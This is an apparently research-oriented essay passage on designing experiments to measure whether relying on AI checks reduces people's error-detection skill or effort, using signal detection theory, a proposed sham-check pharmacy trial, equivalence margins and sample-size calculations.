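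Experiments can also suffer from selection bias if people choose how much help to take. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked for more AI help with logic puzzles when it was cheaper, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. The help may have harmed them, or weaker solvers may have asked for it more often. Researchers can avoid this bias by setting the price at random and comparing everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help, whether or not they took it.

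*Designing Against Deskilling* came closer to this by randomly choosing which of its 704 participants would receive feedback on how much they had relied on an AI while practising fractions. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking the AI for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a problem on the later unaided test by about half. This is better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they can do afterwards, although the feedback may also have made them try harder on the test.

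### Missing more errors without losing ability

A person who starts to miss more errors may have become worse at spotting them, or may want stronger evidence before calling something an error. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish the two by counting both hits (errors the person marks) and false alarms (correct steps the person marks as errors).

Imagine someone reading a proof. Every step makes her more or less suspicious, and flawed steps make her more suspicious on average. She marks a step when her suspicion passes some threshold. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed steps and for correct ones, measured in standard deviations:

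*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If she marks 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct steps, *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Suppose that after a year with an AI check she marks 60% of the errors and 3% of the correct steps. Her *d′* is now 0.25 − (−1.88), which is again about 2.1. She misses twice as many errors, but she can tell flawed steps from correct ones as well as ever. Only her threshold has moved.

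Among 100 flawed and 900 correct steps, the reviewer would miss 20 more errors than before but raise 63 fewer false alarms. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long a false alarm takes to investigate. An AI check could plausibly cause this shift, because if she expects the software to catch what she leaves unmarked, she may stop marking steps she only slightly doubts.

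Sensitivity can also fall while ability stays the same. If she skips a quarter of the steps and judges the rest as well as before, she loses a quarter of her hits and a quarter of her false alarms:

| | Errors marked | Correct steps marked | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Reads everything, but wants stronger evidence | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |
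| Has become worse at telling errors from correct steps | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

Her miss rate is 40% in each of the last three rows. An unchanged *d′* is good evidence against a loss of ability, but a lower *d′* could come from either lost ability or less effort. To tell which, researchers have to give her a reason to search everything and see whether her *d′* recovers.

Someone who finds every error has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction for this adds half a hit and one extra case, so ten hits out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people recognise AI teammates.

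### A trial with a check that never gives a warning

Suppose researchers recruit pharmacy students to review prescription charts. One chart in ten contains a seeded error, meaning a known mistake that the researchers have planted, such as a dose ten times too high. The trial could run as follows:

1. Every student reviews 100 charts alone. If the researchers want to exclude students who can't do the task, they do it now, before anyone has had AI.
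2. The researchers assign students at random to three groups for four weeks of practice. One group has no AI. Another has a real check, which may give a warning after the student submits a chart, and the student can then revise it. The last group has a sham check. These students get the same instructions and see the same screen, but the software never gives a warning.
3. The researchers then remove the software, tell everyone that no check will follow, and test them the same day on 100 new charts.
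4. Four weeks later, they test everyone again. Half of the seeded errors are now of kinds that did not appear in the practice sessions, such as interactions between two drugs.

The software has to lock each chart when the student submits it, so that the researchers can record what the student found before any warning appears. Instructions alone may not be enough. In the essay experiment by Liu and colleagues, 22.5% of the people who were supposed to submit a position and outline before using the AI never submitted an acceptable one.

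Comparing the charts submitted by the sham group with those submitted by the group without AI shows how expecting a check affects students' search for errors. Students in the sham group never receive a warning, so warnings cannot teach or distract them. The real-check group has the same expectation but also receives warnings. If its submitted charts contain fewer errors than the sham group's, the warnings are probably teaching students something. If they contain more errors, students may be becoming less careful as they see the check work.

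In the real-check group, the changes students make after submission show how many errors they correct in response to warnings and how many correct charts they make wrong. The tests without AI show how well students still detect errors when they don't expect a check.

#### Keeping the sham believable

Even a good check would give few warnings, so students might not quickly doubt one that gives none. If students miss 20% of errors, about two remain in every 100 charts, and a check with few false alarms would give about that many warnings. Students also don't know which errors they have missed. Four weeks without any warning might still look odd, so the researchers should ask at the end whether students believed the check was working, and then explain the deception.

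Believing that an AI is involved can also improve performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told 64 people that an AI was adjusting the pace of a letter-recognition task, although the task used no AI. People took in information faster when they thought the AI was on, even if the researchers had said it would make them perform worse. By contrast, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that a fake AI raised people's expectations but not their ratings of the task afterwards.

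If students in the sham group worked better because they felt supported, that could hide a loss of effort. Adding a group of students who believe an AI is improving the layout of the charts, but not looking for errors, could help detect this.

#### Varying what the check gets right

During practice, the researchers should vary whether a chart is unfamiliar to the student separately from whether it is unfamiliar to the AI. They can teach students about some groups of drugs and give them only a reference book for the rest. To include charts unfamiliar to the AI, they can use a checker trained only on adult patients' charts and add some children's charts. This step would be much harder with a commercial language model, because outsiders rarely know what data it was trained on.

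Researchers also need to control when the AI check gives a warning. When a student has missed an error, the check should sometimes give a correct warning and sometimes give none. When a chart is correct, the check should occasionally raise a false alarm. If students mark any doubts before submitting, researchers can see whether the lack of a warning leads students to drop a justified doubt.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to such responses by treating correct advice as the signal. Suppose one student accepts 90% of correct warnings and 60% of false ones, while another accepts 70% and 30%. Both have a *d′* of about 1.0, so they are equally good at telling correct warnings from false ones. The first student is more willing to accept warnings of either kind, which helps if the AI is more accurate than the student and hurts if it is less accurate.

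### What each explanation predicts

If every group misses 20% of errors on the first test, the explanations predict different patterns. Each cell below gives the miss rate for students who have used the real check, followed by the rate for students who have never had AI. All figures are hypothetical and count errors before any warning.

| Explanation | During practice | No AI, same day | No AI, four weeks later |
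|---|---|---|---|
| Effort withdrawal | 30% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Short after-effect | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Lost ability | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% |
| Failure to learn | 20% and 15% | 20% and 10% | 20% and 10% |
| No dependence | 20% and 20% | Gap reliably below 5 points | Gap reliably below 5 points |

The trial needs the first test because a gap of ten points at the end could reflect either lost ability or failure to learn. Students with the check could have become worse, or they could have stayed the same while the others improved. The tests have to be equally hard, so half of the students should get one set of charts first and half the other. Some forgetting over four weeks is normal, so a decline would count as a loss caused by the check only if it were larger than in the group without AI.

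Students who had lost the ability to find errors and students who had become lastingly unwilling to look for them would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, the researchers could offer a much larger bonus for errors found in a randomly chosen half of the charts on the last test. If the gap disappeared on those charts, the students could still find the errors but had needed a reason to try. That would still be cognitive dependence, but a clinic might be able to fix it without retraining anyone.

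If students without AI did better only on the new kinds of error, that would support the worry that people who rely on AI keep their routine skills but lose the general habit of looking for problems. If they did better only on the old kinds, they may just have learned to recognise the errors they practised on.

#### How small a gap would count as refutation

Because no trial can show that the effect of AI is exactly zero, researchers choose an equivalence margin before they see the data. This margin is the largest difference in error detection that they would treat as unimportant. The trial counts against dependence if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below the margin.

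Five percentage points would be a reasonable margin here. On inputs unfamiliar to the AI, the check stops helping the hypothetical clinician from earlier sections once her own miss rate rises from 20% to about 28%. If using AI raised it only to 25%, she and the check together would miss 18% of errors, still fewer than the 20% she missed before. These figures assume that the check doesn't also make her search less. Where a single missed error can kill someone, the margin should be smaller.

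### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of seeded errors needed in each group if every answer is independent:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7))² / 0.10² ≈ 293.

Here 0.25 is the average of the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection.

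Each student sees ten seeded errors on a test, but ten answers from one student are less informative than one answer from each of ten students, because a careful student tends to find most of the errors. The intraclass correlation measures how similar answers from the same student are. If it is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, times as many answers as they would if each came from a different student. That makes about 820 answers per group, or 82 students.

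Analyzing unfamiliar inputs separately requires more students. If only five of the ten errors are on inputs unfamiliar to the AI, detecting the same rise on those inputs takes about 106 students per group.

Refuting dependence is harder than supporting it. If the true gap is zero and both groups miss 20% of errors, the trial needs about 1,005 independent answers per group, or about 281 students, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of five points. With 82 students per group, the confidence interval would typically extend about 6.5 points either side of the estimate, so a trial that found no difference still could not rule out a harmful one. Many small studies could therefore fail to find dependence without giving much evidence against it.

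### Error rates, pay and participants

Experiments often make errors much more common than they are in real work. This saves time, but it also makes people more alert, so they miss a smaller share of errors than they would if errors were rare. In the trial, one chart in ten contains an error. At 45 seconds per chart, a test with ten errors takes 75 minutes. If one chart in 50 contained an error, a test with ten errors would take more than six hours.

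The same problem affects the AI's own mistakes. If the AI misses one error in ten, and one chart in ten contains an error, it misses only one error per 100 charts. Showing each student ten such misses would take 1,000 charts. Making the AI fail more often would teach students to distrust it. It is better to let the AI work well for a long time and then show each student a single critical miss. Each student then gives only one independent answer, so the trial needs the full 293 students per group.

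Pay matters because students who earn the same amount regardless of their performance have little reason to search carefully. But rewards don't always change how people use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no AI or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The researchers found no evidence that this scoring reduced requests for complete answers or improved later unaided scores.

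Online volunteers are cheap enough for a trial of this size and can show whether people search less when they expect a check. They are less useful for studying deskilling, because most have no professional skill to lose. Experts have that skill but are hard to recruit, and the colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway had only 19 and 13 doctors. Researchers could use volunteers to study effort and learning, and study deskilling by following a smaller number of experts for longer, with many cases from each.

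People may also drop out of one group more often than another. Students who rely on the check might quit when it is removed, and the results from those who stay would then make the check look harmless. Researchers should at least count the dropouts in each group and test how much their missing scores could change the result. In the essay experiment, 95 people did not finish the second essay. Liu and colleagues filled in their missing scores with values chosen to weaken the result. The result lost statistical significance only when they assumed that dropouts who had adopted AI text would have scored near the top of their group and dropouts without AI near the bottom of theirs.

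Losing any tool can be disruptive, even if using it hasn't changed a person's ability. In their second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost its assistant. The pharmacy trial could do the same with a panel of general advice.

### What registered trials measure

No trial with all these features seems to have been registered yet, though some registered trials have some of them. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025) appears to be the registration of the trial in which Pakistani doctors received flawed advice from ChatGPT. The plan was to enroll 25 doctors in each group, with the aim of detecting a difference of eight percentage points. The plan does not include a later test without AI, so the trial could measure how doctors respond to bad advice but not whether they had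 come to depend on AI.

Before running their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) explained in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* how they would separate two reasons why people might gain less from AI than they could. They would mathematically combine the AI's estimate with judgements people made without seeing it, which shows what people could achieve if they kept up their effort. They would then combine the estimate with judgements people made after seeing it. If the second combination performed worse, that would suggest people had gathered less information of their own when they could see the AI's estimate.

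Each person judged assisted and unassisted statements in random order, so data from such an experiment could also be used to test whether people do worse without the AI just after using it. But everyone began with five assisted practice statements, so nobody was completely new to the AI when the main task started. The plan also didn't include a follow-up test days or weeks later, and people saw the AI's estimate before answering rather than after.

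### Switching a real check off at random

Hospitals and clinics could test some of the same questions during ordinary work. In a small, randomly chosen share of visits, the software could send its warnings to a supervisor instead of the clinician. The supervisor would step in if the patient was in danger. To the clinician, these visits would look like ones in which the AI had found no problem. A sham check would be hard to justify in this setting because patients would go without protection for weeks.

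The clinic could also choose days at random to go without the check and announce them in advance. If it introduces the program gradually and decides by lottery who gets it first, the clinicians still waiting can serve as a comparison group without AI.

Suppose clinicians who have used the program for a year miss 30% of errors in visits where researchers secretly withhold its warnings, and 24% on days when they know there is no check. Clinicians still waiting for the program miss 20%. The difference between 30% and 24% reflects less effort when people expect a check. The difference between 24% and 20% reflects a longer-lasting effect, either because the program's users have lost some skill or because the others have gained more. Researchers could tell which by also testing both groups before the program starts.

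The AI's records can't provide these miss rates because they leave out the errors that the AI didn't detect. Independent experts would have to review a random sample of visits, including many with no warning, without knowing which clinicians had the AI. Unfamiliar inputs would be rare in such a sample, so the experts should also review visits of kinds that the AI's training data barely covered.

Clinicians might be unusually careful on the first day without the program, because the announcement reminds them that nobody will catch their mistakes. Several such days in a row would give a better idea of how they normally work alone.
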